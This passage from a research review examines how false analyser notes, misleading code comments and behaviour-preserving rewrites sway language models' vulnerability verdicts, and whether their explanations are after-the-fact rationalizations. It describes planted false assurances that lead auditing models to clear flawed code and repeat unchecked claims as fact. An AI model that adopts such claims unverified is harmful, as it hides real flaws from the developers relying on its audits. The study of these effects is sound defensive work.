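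The assurance shift, the alarm shift and the asymmetry between them, as defined earlier, are all based on comparing false notes with true notes about the same operations. Any note draws the model's attention to a place in the code, so comparing a false note with no note would mix that effect with the effect of the falsehood. A negative shift means that the false notes pushed verdicts away from their claim. With false assurances, deepseek-chat cleared a net seven more of the 83 vulnerable functions than with true notes, a shift of about +0.08. With false alarms, it cleared eight more of the 67 patched functions that had both kinds of note than with true notes, so its alarm shift is about −0.12. Its asymmetry is therefore about +0.20.

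### More suspicion, about the same discrimination

In the runs without notes, the flash model with reasoning off flagged 36% of all functions and found 45% of the vulnerable ones. With reasoning on, it flagged 69% of all functions and found 78% of the vulnerable ones, but it cleared only 36% of the patched functions.

The study set has equal numbers of patched and vulnerable functions, so the overall flag rate is the average of recall and the false positive rate. With reasoning off, the false positive rate is therefore 27%, and d′ is z(0.45) − z(0.27) = −0.13 + 0.61, or about 0.49. With reasoning on, some answers contained no verdict, so the false positive rate can be estimated in two ways. Counting every patched function the model did not clear as flagged gives a rate of 64% and a d′ of 0.77 − 0.36 = 0.41. Calculating the rate from the overall flag rate of 69% gives 60% and a d′ of 0.52.

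| Flash model, no notes | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 45% | 27% | 0.49 | +0.37 |
| Reasoning on | 78% | 60–64% | 0.41–0.52 | −0.51 to −0.57 |

Reasoning moved c by about 0.9, roughly as far as the two stakes sentences moved Qwen3 Coder in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues. The model went from a bias against flagging code to a bias toward flagging it, while discrimination stayed about the same. Liu and Gao interpret their figures the same way. But the evidence for the change in bias is much stronger than the evidence that discrimination stayed the same. Each d′ here has a standard error of about 0.13, so the data are compatible with a real gain or loss of as much as 0.4.

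They do not explain why reasoning made the model more suspicious. One plausible reason is that the model sees a function without its callers, so a longer search nearly always finds some pointer or length with no visible check, even in a patched function.

True notes changed little in either mode. Showing every note the analyser produced raised accuracy by two points in both modes, and neither gain was significant. When shown only the relevant notes, however, the model with reasoning on cleared 13 points more of the patched functions (p = 0.036) and found 4 points fewer of the vulnerable ones. True notes about the right operation seem to have made it somewhat less inclined to call code vulnerable.

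### False assurances in the two modes

The next table shows recall on vulnerable functions under true notes and false assurances, and the share of patched functions each model cleared under true notes and false alarms. It covers the two flash modes, deepseek-v4-pro (a larger DeepSeek model) with reasoning on, and Alibaba's qwen-plus with reasoning off.

| Model | Reasoning | Vulnerable functions found, true notes → false assurances | Patched functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
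|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | Off | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.79 |
| deepseek-flash | On | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.37 → 0.55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | On | 0.97 → 0.83 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| qwen-plus | Off | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.31 → 0.39 |

With reasoning off, the false assurances made the flash model miss ten vulnerable functions it had caught without them and catch one it had missed, so its detection rate fell 11 points (p = 0.012). With reasoning on, it newly missed three and newly caught six. Taken alone, those two rows suggest that reasoning protects a model against false reassurance.

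The third row shows a change in the opposite direction. The larger model, which also reasons, lost four functions and gained none, a fall of 14 points. Each call took about six minutes, so Liu and Gao ran the model on only 60 pairs, 29 of which had a usable false assurance, and the fall is not significant (p = 0.125). They did not run it with reasoning off, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, but it does not support the idea that a larger reasoning model is safe from false assurances.

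### How a lean towards "vulnerable" passes for resistance

The ceiling on recall affects this comparison too. The fall from 0.75 to 0.64 in deepseek-chat is a shift of 0.32 on the z scale. The same shift would take a model only from 0.87 to 0.79, or from 0.97 to 0.94. Reasoning raised the flash model's starting recall, so it would have looked more resistant in percentage points even if the false assurances had shifted it just as far on the z scale.

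That does not explain the whole difference. With an equal shift, the reasoning mode would have lost about eight points, but the confidence interval around its actual change runs from −4 to +11. It does seem to have been somewhat steadier on these 83 functions, though not because it openly refuted the notes more often. Liu and Gao searched the answers for statements that a note was wrong and found them in 14% of the reasoning mode's answers to false assurances, compared with 28% when reasoning was off. The model may have dismissed some notes in the reasoning that precedes its answer, which this count would miss.

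A likelier explanation, though the study does not test it, is that the reasoning mode flagged the functions for other reasons. A false assurance covers only the operations near the patch, so the model can accept that one index is within bounds and still flag the function over an unrelated pointer. The scoring counts that as a correct detection. The model also flags around 60% of functions whose known flaw is gone, so it evidently does flag code for other reasons.

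The results for qwen-plus in the same study are a reason not to trust this kind of steadiness. That model also leans heavily towards "vulnerable", and false assurances lowered its recall by only one point on the study set. On 300 further pairs, its recall under true notes was almost the same, at 0.89, but false assurances lowered it to 0.78 (p = 0.005). For deepseek-chat, the loss shrank from 11 points on the study set to 6 on the new pairs, which was no longer significant. In an unplanned analysis, Liu and Gao pooled the separate sets for each model and found that both models had lost 8 points. They ran the flash model's reasoning mode only on the study set, so it is unknown whether its steadiness would hold on new pairs any better than that of qwen-plus.

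The on/off comparison is also limited to one model from one vendor. Both DeepSeek models with reasoning ran at low effort, so it is unclear whether longer reasoning would have led to more checking or only to more suspicion. The model names carry no date, so the comparison also depends on the vendor serving the same underlying model under both names.

### Seven more models, all with reasoning off

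Liu and Gao devised their direction-aware measure after seeing the results for these first four configurations, so they tested it again on models they had not yet used. Before running them, they fixed the hypothesis, the models and the analysis script in a registration document and recorded digital fingerprints of the files. They published the document only after collecting the data, so outsiders have to trust that it was written beforehand.

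The seven new models came from four vendors (Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek), and all ran with reasoning off. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% interval +0.10 to +0.24), and it was positive for six of them. False assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11 on average, while false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. Four models lost a significant share of their detections: 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. No false alarm significantly lowered accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

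The exception among the seven was kimi-k2.6, which neither kind of falsehood moved. It flagged 79% of functions even under true notes and cleared only 22% of the patched ones. The newer kimi-k3 lost 19 points. A large part of this contrast may be due to kimi-k2.6 flagging so many functions, so recall alone doesn't show that kimi-k3 is more gullible.

The replication includes newer and larger models, but it doesn't show how the same models would do with reasoning on. The two Qwen 3.7 models at opposite ends of Alibaba's range, flash and max, lost almost the same number of points. Several of the models were released in mid-2026, and they were no steadier than deepseek-chat. That is fairly good evidence that being recent doesn't by itself make a model immune to false assurances.

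The asymmetry also remained in the flash model with reasoning on, at about +0.14 by the accuracy figures, compared with about +0.20 with reasoning off. Without reasoning, false assurances misled the model and false alarms backfired, and only the second effect remained when reasoning was on.

### Why false alarms backfired

Most models cleared a patched function more often when its notes falsely claimed that a check was missing than when the notes were true. For the flash model, the increase was 12 points with reasoning off and 18 with it on, both significant (p = 0.008).

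Liu and Gao found an explanation in the text of the answers. Faced with an alarm, a model typically goes to the operation in question, quotes the check that is supposedly missing, and concludes that the note is a false positive. Faced with an assurance, it more often repeats the claim as fact without looking for the check. With reasoning off, the flash model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. With reasoning on, it disputed 49% and 14%, and the larger reasoning model disputed 26% and 7%. These figures are lower bounds because the phrase search used to count disputes missed about a quarter of those found by human-style annotation. Two language models that labelled a sample of the answers put the rejection rate at 70–81% for alarms and 43–50% for assurances.

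Another possible explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms, because the model must establish that a check is missing rather than find one that exists. To test this, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat, in separate calls, to compare each claim with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, and wrongly refuted only 2% of the true guarantees. So the model could usually have caught the false assurances that misled it in the audits.

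In the same test, the gap was wider when counted by function. Of 57 pairs that had both kinds of falsehood, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 and every false alarm in 48, so part of the difficulty is real. But the model also refuted 45% of the true concerns, which suggests a general scepticism about alarms. Some of the backfire may come from that scepticism rather than from a careful look at the guard, because a model that dismissed all alarms would also clear more patched functions.

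Extra reasoning may not get a model to check a false assurance, even when the model is able to check it. Reasoning gave the two reasoning models space to check, but their dispute rates were low, which suggests that a lack of space was not the problem. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found something similar outside code. It tested how models weigh sources with thinking on and off, and found that the weakness arises before the reasoning starts and that reasoning did not correct it.

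### Instructions that failed and a separate check that worked

Liu and Gao tested eight ways of presenting the notes so that models would check assurances as they check alarms, all with reasoning off. The first four changed only the audit prompt. Rewording each guarantee as something "to verify" looked effective on the study set, where it raised recall under false assurances from 0.64 to 0.82. Telling the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note raised recall by 11 points, but this was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Printing the cited source line beside the note had no effect, even though that line contradicted the claim. Deleting all the guarantees did not help either, and it lowered recall by 10 points when the notes were true.

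They then tested the winning rewording on 192 pairs they had not used to choose it. Recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.45, with ten functions newly detected and five no longer detected (p = 0.30). The earlier result had exaggerated the benefit because they picked the best of four prompts on the same 83 functions used to judge them. Other claims that a sentence in the prompt cures suggestibility should also be tested on new examples.

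The remedy that held up checks the claims in a separate call before the audit. This call compares each claim with the code and marks it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The audit prompt then lists the refuted claims separately, under a heading stating that the code contradicts them. Liu and Gao developed this method on one set of pairs, froze it, and ran it once on 300 new pairs. Under false assurances, the recall of deepseek-chat rose from 0.54 to 0.66, with 23 functions gained and six lost (p = 0.002). The recall of qwen-plus rose from 0.78 to 0.84 under false assurances (p = 0.13) and fell by five points under true notes, but neither change was significant.

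The test has no matching false positive rate, so recall could have risen because the model flagged more code overall. But the checking call rarely refuted a true guarantee, and a warning that appears mostly when a guarantee is false is useful evidence for the audit.

Showing the refuted claims also worked better than silently removing them, which gained only six points on the development pairs. Asking the model for a verdict before giving it any notes gained five. The method that worked uses extra computation to answer one narrow question, whether a given line contains a given check, while a general reasoning mode doesn't direct the computation to any particular question. Nobody has tried the separate verification step on a model with reasoning on.

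### Evidence first in code-smell detection

Liu and Gao cite *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (Fahad, Asif and Tawhid, 2026), a study in which models adopted false premises about code unless the prompt made them reason from evidence first. A code smell is a sign of poor design, such as an oversized class or an overlong method, and not a security flaw. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid used two small models without a reasoning mode, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion), on code, about a fifth of which contained a smell.

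Their three leading prompts all stated that the code was clean, citing good design principles, a static analysis without warnings, or the user's complete confidence. These prompts changed between 38% and 73% of the verdicts compared with a neutral prompt. Under all three, Qwen missed every case of "feature envy", where a method relies too much on another class. But each prompt also told the model to answer "none", so some of this agreement is just the model following that instruction.

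The reported rates of false agreement, up to 100%, appear to count every answer of "none", including the correct ones. Fahad and colleagues define the measure as incorrect agreements divided by all biased prompts, which could not go much above 20% because four-fifths of the code is clean.

The paper's remedy lists the user's statement as an unverified claim, has the model work through a checklist of structural signs, and bases the verdict on how many it finds. The share of changed verdicts fell to between 12% and 27% for three of the smells. It stayed between 41% and 46% for the fourth, data classes, which hold data and do little else. The paper's summary range of 12–26% leaves this smell out. For overlong methods, Qwen reached a recall of 0.63 with a precision of 0.64, far above the one-fifth share of smelly code, so it was detecting something. For data classes, its recall rose from at most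 0.04 to 0.35, but its precision stayed at 0.18, about what random flagging would achieve, so the remedy only made the model flag more.

Because the new prompt changed several things at once, the study cannot show that reasoning from evidence caused the effect. The label "unverified" may account for much of it. That label resembles the rewording that failed on new pairs for vulnerability verdicts, and Fahad and colleagues did not repeat their test on new code.

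### Effort levels without any framing

Other researchers have varied reasoning more widely than Liu and Gao, but without changing the framing. Their results bear on the more basic question of whether reasoning helps a model tell vulnerable code from its repaired version. A model that does this better has less need to rely on cues in the framing.

*SBVUL* uses two agents that can search the whole repository, one to propose exploitable statements and one to confirm or reject them. It flags a function if the second agent confirms at least one statement. On 200 PrimeVul pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort flagged 88.5% of the vulnerable functions and 52% of the patched ones, a d′ of about 1.15. At its "xhigh" setting it flagged 93.5% and 54%, a d′ of about 1.41. This time the gain is not just a change in the threshold, but its standard error is about 0.2 and each setting ran only once. The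 higher setting cost 3.5 times as much.

Reasoning helped the open models in the same study in different ways. On 49 pairs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with thinking off named an exploitable statement in 59% of the vulnerable functions during the first stage, and 4.9% of the statements it proposed across both versions were correct. With thinking at the high setting, its hit rate rose to 73% and its precision to 12.4%. At the maximum setting, the hit rate rose to 78% but precision fell to 10.3%. In the second stage, Qwen 3.8 found 52 vulnerable functions with reasoning and 51 without, and reasoning mainly reduced its wrong accusations.

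Reasoning did better here than with the flash model, whose d′ was unchanged. One difference is that these agents could look up callers and type definitions, so they had more evidence to reason about. An isolated function may not contain what a model needs to confirm or rule out a suspected vulnerability, however long it reasons.

Reasoning can also make models less likely to flag code as vulnerable. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) compares models trained on vulnerability data with and without written reasoning. With the reasoning, the recall of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on paired code fell from 73% to 46%. If the test set was balanced, as its pairing implies, the reported F1 scores correspond to a false positive rate of about 51% without reasoning and 30% with it, and a d′ of about 0.6 and 0.4. The threshold moved a long way towards "safe", and discrimination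 did not improve. Similarly, in the older *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (2025), reasoning models were the best at verifying patches but weaker at detecting flaws. The direction of the shift seems to depend on the model and its training.

A lean toward one verdict cannot help a model on tasks where it has to produce something that works. In *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerability discovery through input prediction, GLM-5.1 passed 25.0%, 28.3% and 38.3% of 60 trials at low, medium and high effort when it received feedback. Without feedback, the rates were 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. High effort was best in both cases, but medium effort did not reliably improve on low. In *VulnRepairEval* (2025), Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters repaired 8.7% of vulnerabilities with thinking on and none with it off.

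The most careful experiment on reasoning effort concerns ordinary bugs. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to the web framework Django at low, medium and high effort. Under stricter tests, 55 of the patches were wrong and 35 were correct. Opus accepted 37 of the wrong patches at low effort and 25 at high effort, and it rejected two correct ones at every level. Counting a rejection as a flag, its d′ rose from about 1.1 to 1.7, but two false alarms are too few for a reliable estimate. Sonnet and Haiku also caught more wrong patches at high effort than at low.

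At low effort, Opus skipped reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews and accepted the patch every time, six times wrongly. More effort made it more likely to reject patches, just as reasoning had made the flash model more likely to flag code, but Opus's false alarms did not increase. These reviewers could also run the code and write their own tests.

Uncertain labels weaken the result. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may check behaviour that the reported bug doesn't require, and seven of Opus's twelve extra catches were among those 32. Without those patches, the advantage of high effort is no longer statistically reliable for any model. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that makes this kind of review tool. Shen and colleagues describe the experiment as the first of a series. A later one is meant to vary a note from the patch's author, so the series would test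 both a framing cue and the effort setting on the same kind of review.

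## Verdicts on rewritten code that behaves the same

The effort experiments varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the code fixed, whereas rewriting tests change the code's text without changing its behaviour. If longer reasoning leads a model to work out what a program does, a reasoning model's verdicts should change less often after a rewrite than those of a model that answers immediately.

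The following invented C function returns one entry from a table.

```c
int read_item(int *table, int size, int index) {
    if (index >= size) return -1;
    return table[index];
}
```

The check rejects indexes that are too large but accepts negative ones, so a caller who passes −1 makes the function read memory before the start of the table. The second version has new names and a line of code that never runs.

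```c
int f(int *a, int b, int c) {
    if (0) b = b + 1;
    if (c >= b) return -1;
    return a[c];
}
```

The two functions do the same thing on every input, so they share the flaw, and a verdict based on what the code does must be the same for both. If a model flags the first and clears the second, the difference comes from chance or from a surface feature of the text, perhaps the word `index`, which often appears near this kind of bug.

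A model has some reason to change its verdict when names change, but none when only extra whitespace is added. If it sees one function without its callers, it can reasonably take a parameter called `checked_index` as weak evidence that somebody has checked the index, as human readers do.

### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

The usual starting point is SecLLMHolmes, the framework that Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) built for their study of renamed functions and altered whitespace, presented in 2024 as *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*. It has 228 code scenarios, of which 48 are handwritten, 30 come from real CVEs and 150 are rewritten versions. In October 2023 the researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two chat models based on Google's PaLM 2 and three sizes of CodeLlama. Vendors had not yet released models trained to reason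 at length, so the results are not direct evidence about reasoning models.

Eighty-four of the rewritten scenarios have trivial edits such as random names, unreachable code or added whitespace. The other 66 have edits designed to mislead, such as a function name that suggests a verdict or a risky-looking library call used safely. In one case, extra whitespace reversed a PaLM 2 model's verdict on a function that can write past the end of a buffer. The buffer allows for at most four characters per encoded character, but an ampersand becomes five. Before the edit, the model correctly called the code vulnerable but for the wrong reason, that the input might exceed 32 characters, which an earlier line rules out. After the edit, the model judged the buffer large enough.

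According to the abstract, such edits can lead PaLM 2 to incorrect answers in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 17%. These figures seem to mix verdicts with explanations. Ullah and colleagues' published counts reproduce both percentages if one pools the misleading edits and, for each edit and prompt, takes the larger of the number of spoiled verdicts and the number of spoiled explanations. When only verdicts are counted, the misleading edits turned a right answer into a wrong one in 19% of cases for the PaLM 2 chat model and 9% for GPT-4. The trivial edits did so in 8% and 5%.

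Some edits lowered accuracy far more than these averages suggest. Giving an unsafe function a name that called it non-vulnerable worked like a false assurance in the prompt. When the prompt was a plain question, both PaLM 2 models and the largest CodeLlama each lost 8 or 9 correct answers out of 12 after this edit. GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, lost none.

Asking models to work step by step had no consistent effect. Trivial edits overturned 12 of GPT-4's verdicts, all under one prompt that gave it an expert's role and told it to proceed in steps. Under the same prompt, its verdicts held up best against misleading edits. Trivial edits overturned none of CodeLlama's verdicts under the plain question, but this was because it readily called code vulnerable. In the consistency tests, it called patched programs vulnerable every time it was asked that question.

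### Ten models on rewritten test programs

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, repeated this kind of test with six standard and four reasoning models. They drew 100 programs, 20 for each of five CWE types, from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small synthetic programs with known flaws. First they removed comments, names and printed messages that gave the answer away. Then they applied 26 kinds of semantics-preserving edit, including renaming and adding dead code, without changing the lines that contain the flaw. Every rewritten program had to compile, and two researchers checked that its behaviour was unchanged.

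A model gets credit for a vulnerable program only if it flags the program and names the right cause, with GPT-5 judging the cause against a reference. On a patched program, it loses credit only if it still reports the repaired flaw, not if it raises a different concern. The table gives F1 scores before and after the rewrite, under a prompt that does not name the type of flaw and one that does.

| Model | Reasoning model | Flaw type not named | Flaw type named |
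|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | No | 28 → 9 | 20 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | No | 20 → 14 | 5 → 2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | No | 41 → 19 | 44 → 23 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 50 → 12 | 67 → 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 52 → 12 | 69 → 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 40 → 24 | 51 → 58 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 89 → 72 | 89 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 75 → 58 | 87 → 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 69 → 23 | 96 → 80 |
| Grok-4 | Yes | 69 → 24 | 93 → 73 |

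After the code was rewritten, scores fell by an average of 26.7 points when the prompt didn't name the flaw type and 14.5 points when it did. Reasoning models lost more points than the others, 31 against 24 without the type and 19 against 12 with it. But they lost a smaller share of their starting scores, 42% against 61% without the type and 21% against 27% with it. Which group is steadier therefore depends on the measure, since a model that starts at 20 can lose at most 20 points. Reasoning models still scored much higher after the rewrite, averaging 72 against 31 when the prompt named the type.

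The two DeepSeek models make a better comparison than the group averages because DeepSeek trained R1 from the base model behind V3, so they are the same size and differ mainly in the training for reasoning. When not given the flaw type, V3 lost 40 points and R1 lost 17. When given it, V3 lost 25 and R1 lost 16. This is the best evidence from these models that training for reasoning makes an analysis depend less on how the code looks.

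Reasoning does not always keep a model's verdicts stable when code is rewritten without changing its behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 are both reasoning models, yet after the rewrite both fell to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4 when the prompt did not name the type of flaw. The underlying counts, which can be recovered from the published precision and recall, help explain why. Before the rewrite, Gemini named the right flaw in 38 of 50 vulnerable programs and raised 22 false alarms on patched ones. Afterwards, it named the right flaw in 12 of 52 and raised 41 false alarms. The two sets do not match exactly, since the numbers of vulnerable programs differ. Grok-4's correct identifications fell from 37 to 13, and its false alarms rose from 20 to 45.

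Gemini and Grok were probably calling more code vulnerable after the rewrite, so they may still have been right about many of the vulnerable programs, but for the wrong reason. Lu and colleagues did not test that explanation, but it fits the results under the other prompt, which told the models which flaw to look for. With that prompt, Gemini raised only 5 false alarms after the rewrite and Grok raised 13.

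Rewriting the code without changing its behavior made all four reasoning models less accurate. Each found 7 to 14 fewer flaws and raised more false alarms. A change in willingness to flag code would have moved both counts in the same direction, as most of the prompt cues did in the experiments by Shahriar and colleagues. Here the counts moved in opposite directions, so the rewritten code was harder for the models to judge.

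Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model whose F1 score rose after the rewrite. Lu and colleagues suggest that its developer may have trained it against such edits, because its answers mentioned them. The counts better support a simpler explanation, that Claude flagged nearly everything and this raised its F1 score. It named the right flaw 41 times, up from 26, but its false alarms also rose from 25 to 49.

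Larger standard models started with higher scores, but their size did little to protect them against rewritten code. When the flaw type was not named, the three smallest models lost 16 points on average and the three larger ones lost 31, leaving the two groups almost level at 14 and 16. When it was named, the larger three still led 50 to 13 after the rewrite, though two of them had lost 20 points or more. Among the four reasoning models, QwQ, with a modest 32 billion parameters, scored best on rewritten code when the type was not named and worst when it was.

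### What small synthetic programs can show

Lu and colleagues used Juliet because real vulnerabilities often span several functions and depend on a project's build, so an automatic rewrite might alter the flaw itself, though other researchers have tested agents on rewritten real projects. Juliet programs are self-contained, so a compiler and a human reader can confirm that an edit didn't change a program's behavior. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models respond to surface text.

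They also call the result a conservative lower bound, arguing that a model whose verdicts shift with small changes to simple programs deserves even less trust on hard ones. This is a reasonable judgement about trust, but it does not give the size of the effect on real code, which could be smaller. The top models start with high scores on Juliet, so their scores have a lot of room to drop. On real CVEs, where about three in ten correct verdicts came with a wrong reason, Grok-4, Gemini and R1 scored only about 29 to 50 on the same measure.

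Some of the drop may also reflect lost familiarity. Juliet has been public for years, so the models probably saw its programs in training, and rewriting removes the familiar wording. Recognition matters less for code that no model has seen. It is also unclear from the paper whether the "original" scores come from the programs before or after the researchers removed the telltale comments and names. If they come from before, some of the drop is due to losing those hints.

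The 26 kinds of edit are meant to change the text as much as possible, which ordinary maintenance seldom does. The single score for the whole set doesn't show which edits did the harm. It also doesn't show how many of the verdicts themselves changed, because a correct verdict with the wrong cause counts as a miss.

### Comments that vouch for the code

Code comments can also give false assurances. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether such comments hide vulnerabilities. Liu and Gao cite the study, but its result is the opposite of what their findings on false notes would suggest.

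Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, typically 15 to 60 lines long and each with one vulnerability. Every program came in several versions with identical executable code. One had no comments, and another had comments that cited an invented security review and told the reader not to report the flaw. The next table shows the share of flaws that each of eight models detected in these two versions. "Lost" counts the flaws a model detected without comments but missed with the misleading ones, and "gained" counts the reverse.

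| Model | No comments (%) | Misleading comments (%) | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1 | 92.0 | 5 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 1 / 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0 | 91.9 | 3 / 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.9 | 4 / 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0 | 93.0 | 1 / 5 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 72.0 | 71.0 | 12 / 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 70.0 | 72.0 | 10 / 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 (16B) | 53.0 | 58.0 | 12 / 17 |

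No difference was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.219). More elaborate comments, which named invented reviewers or cited real security standards, were no more effective on a subset of 30 programs. Since the 16-billion-parameter model was no more susceptible than Opus 4.6, Thornton concludes that resistance to misleading comments does not depend on a model's ability.

The last column complicates that conclusion because the three open models changed their result on 22 to 29 of the 100 programs, even though the changes cancelled out. Opus 4.6 changed on one. Thornton ran each combination once, so these changes could be noise or comments shifting results in both directions. The larger commercial models still gave steadier answers, though they also had less room to change because their detection rates were above 89%.

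Noise of that size also hides real effects. Thornton calculates that the test would almost certainly pick up a 10-point loss of detection, but the calculation assumes ten lost detections and no gains. Because the open models' verdicts also change through noise, a 10-point loss might appear as 17 detections lost and 7 gained, for which the same test gives a p-value of about 0.06.

The scoring probably favours the null result too. A flaw counted as detected if the model's answer contained one of a list of keywords for it, so a model that accepted a comment about SQL injection and repeated it could score a detection. Thornton argues that any such bias cancels because answers for both versions are scored with the same keywords, but the version without comments contains nothing to repeat. A manual check found one such echo in 14 answers, so the bias is likely small. Every program was vulnerable,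 so the study has no false positive rate, and a model that reported every likely flaw would look immune to comments.

The programs may be the main reason Thornton's results differ from those of Liu and Gao, whose false assurances lowered deepseek-chat's recall by 11 points on real C functions. Thornton confirmed that static analysis tools could find each flaw, and a conspicuous flaw in a 40-line program leaves a model little doubt, so a comment is unlikely to change its verdict. The one comment that misled three models accompanied a Java program whose authorization check runs over several steps. That agrees with Shahriar and colleagues' finding that cues work best on bugs that need tracing, but this is evidence from only one program.

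Thornton's result is good evidence that static comments claiming a past review rarely hide obvious flaws from current models. The result doesn't extend to edits in general, because *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2026) reports that small changes to code misled reasoning models as well as ordinary ones.

### The same weakness when models predict output

Evidence from other tasks suggests that models depend on surface text in more than security judgements, so the cause may not lie only in how they learned to recognise vulnerabilities. Thornton points to CodeCrash, a 2025 benchmark by Lam and colleagues, in which misleading comments, names and documentation lowered performance on code-reasoning tasks by 23.2% on average. Reasoning models were also affected.

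Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, asked nine models to predict what Python programs return. They rewrote the programs in five ways, such as giving variables random names or unrolling a loop (moving its last round or two out of the loop and writing them separately). On one set of contest programs, unrolling cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 97% to 29% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 30%. They conclude that larger models or more training on code will not fix this weakness.

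The loop-unrolling results look too uniform to support that conclusion. All nine models, from a 3-billion-parameter model to frontier models, kept between 24% and 33% of their original score. That is what one would expect if only about 30% of the programs had a loop that could be unrolled and the rest were counted as failures.

Renaming variables gives firmer evidence. GPT-5.2 was right on 98.5% of the programs after their variables were given random names, so nearly every program must have had a renamed version. Gemini 3 dropped from 100% to 68% under the same edit, and from 77% to 66% on a second set of programs. Renaming therefore had little or no effect on one frontier model but lowered the other's accuracy, on a task unrelated to security.

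## Whether explanations follow the code or the prompt

A model can correctly call code vulnerable and still name the wrong cause, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 may have done on the rewritten Juliet programs. These wrong explanations do practical harm. *TitanCA* (2026), an account of a system of language-model agents that found more than 100 CVEs, describes developers who discard a whole warning after noticing a flaw in its explanation. Explanations also help in studying framing, because they are the nearest thing to a record of how a model reached its verdict.

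### What the rationalization hypothesis claims

The rationalization hypothesis is that the prompt determines the verdict and the model then writes an analysis to fit it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer that exists before the written reasoning a pre-committed answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must help cause the answer, and the answer must depend on them. A rationalization fails the second condition because the verdict would have been the same with different steps or none.

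Whether an explanation is true doesn't establish whether the model's verdict depended on it. A model can recognise an unchecked index immediately, reach its verdict, and only then explain the flaw correctly. It can also misread a loop, reason carefully from that mistake, and reach a wrong verdict that did depend on its reasoning.

To test the hypothesis, researchers have to change the reasoning or the prompt and see whether the model's answer changes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes earlier experiments that removed the reasoning or replaced it with faulty reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes others, run on Claude models, that cut the reasoning short, planted mistakes in it or paraphrased it. If a model is told that a function is safe and answers "safe" just as often without reasoning, the reasoning did not produce the verdict. It would also support the hypothesis if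 a model described the same line in contradictory ways under opposite prompts, each time to suit the prompt. It would count against the hypothesis if a planted mistake changed the verdict, if the model dropped false claims and kept true ones, or if an alarming prompt led it to name more of the real flaws.

Liu and Gao's results provide a little of this evidence. Their models often restated a false assurance as fact, although one of the models could usually refute such claims in a separate call. Most other audits of explanations used neutral prompts, so they measure how often explanations are wrong without a leading prompt. Any effect of a leading prompt has to be distinguished from that baseline error rate.

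### An audit of 114 CVEs and their patches

The audit covering the most models comes from Lu and colleagues, in the same study as the Juliet experiment. They showed ten models the vulnerable and patched versions of the code for 114 CVEs, together with related definitions and callers from the project. One prompt asked a neutral question, and the other named the type of flaw. GPT-5 then compared each explanation with a reference account of the real cause, which it had itself compiled from the CVE entries, commits and developers' discussions.

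The models gave the right verdict in 2,394 of 4,560 answers (52.5%), and in 725 of those correct answers (30.3%) the explanation did not match the real cause. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, put the share of mismatched explanations at 36.4%. Guessing on vulnerable–patched pairs would give the right verdict about half the time, so many of the correct verdicts were luck and would not necessarily come with the right explanation.

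Naming the type of flaw in the prompt raised the number of correct verdicts only from 1,172 to 1,222, but the number that also had the right reason rose from 766 to 903. The share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons fell from 34.6% to 26.1%. Much of the benefit came from null-pointer errors, where the share of all answers with mismatched reasoning dropped from 72.5% to 52.0%. For the other four of the five most common types, that share fell by at most six points. The prompt that names the flaw type is at most weakly leading, because it asks whether the flaw is present without asserting that it is, and it asks the same question about the patched code. It also includes part of the explanation, which makes a match easier.

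GPT-5's errors as a judge seem to have a limited effect on these figures. Two of the researchers checked 400 of its judgements and disagreed with 9.0% of those that found a mismatch and 1.5% of those that found a match. If those rates hold among the correct verdicts, the true share of wrong reasons is about 29%. Errors common to the references and the grading are harder to rule out, because GPT-5 wrote the references and also graded against them. However, the researchers sampled 100 of the references that GPT-5 had resolved without human help and found support for the stated cause in all of them.

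### Standard and reasoning models

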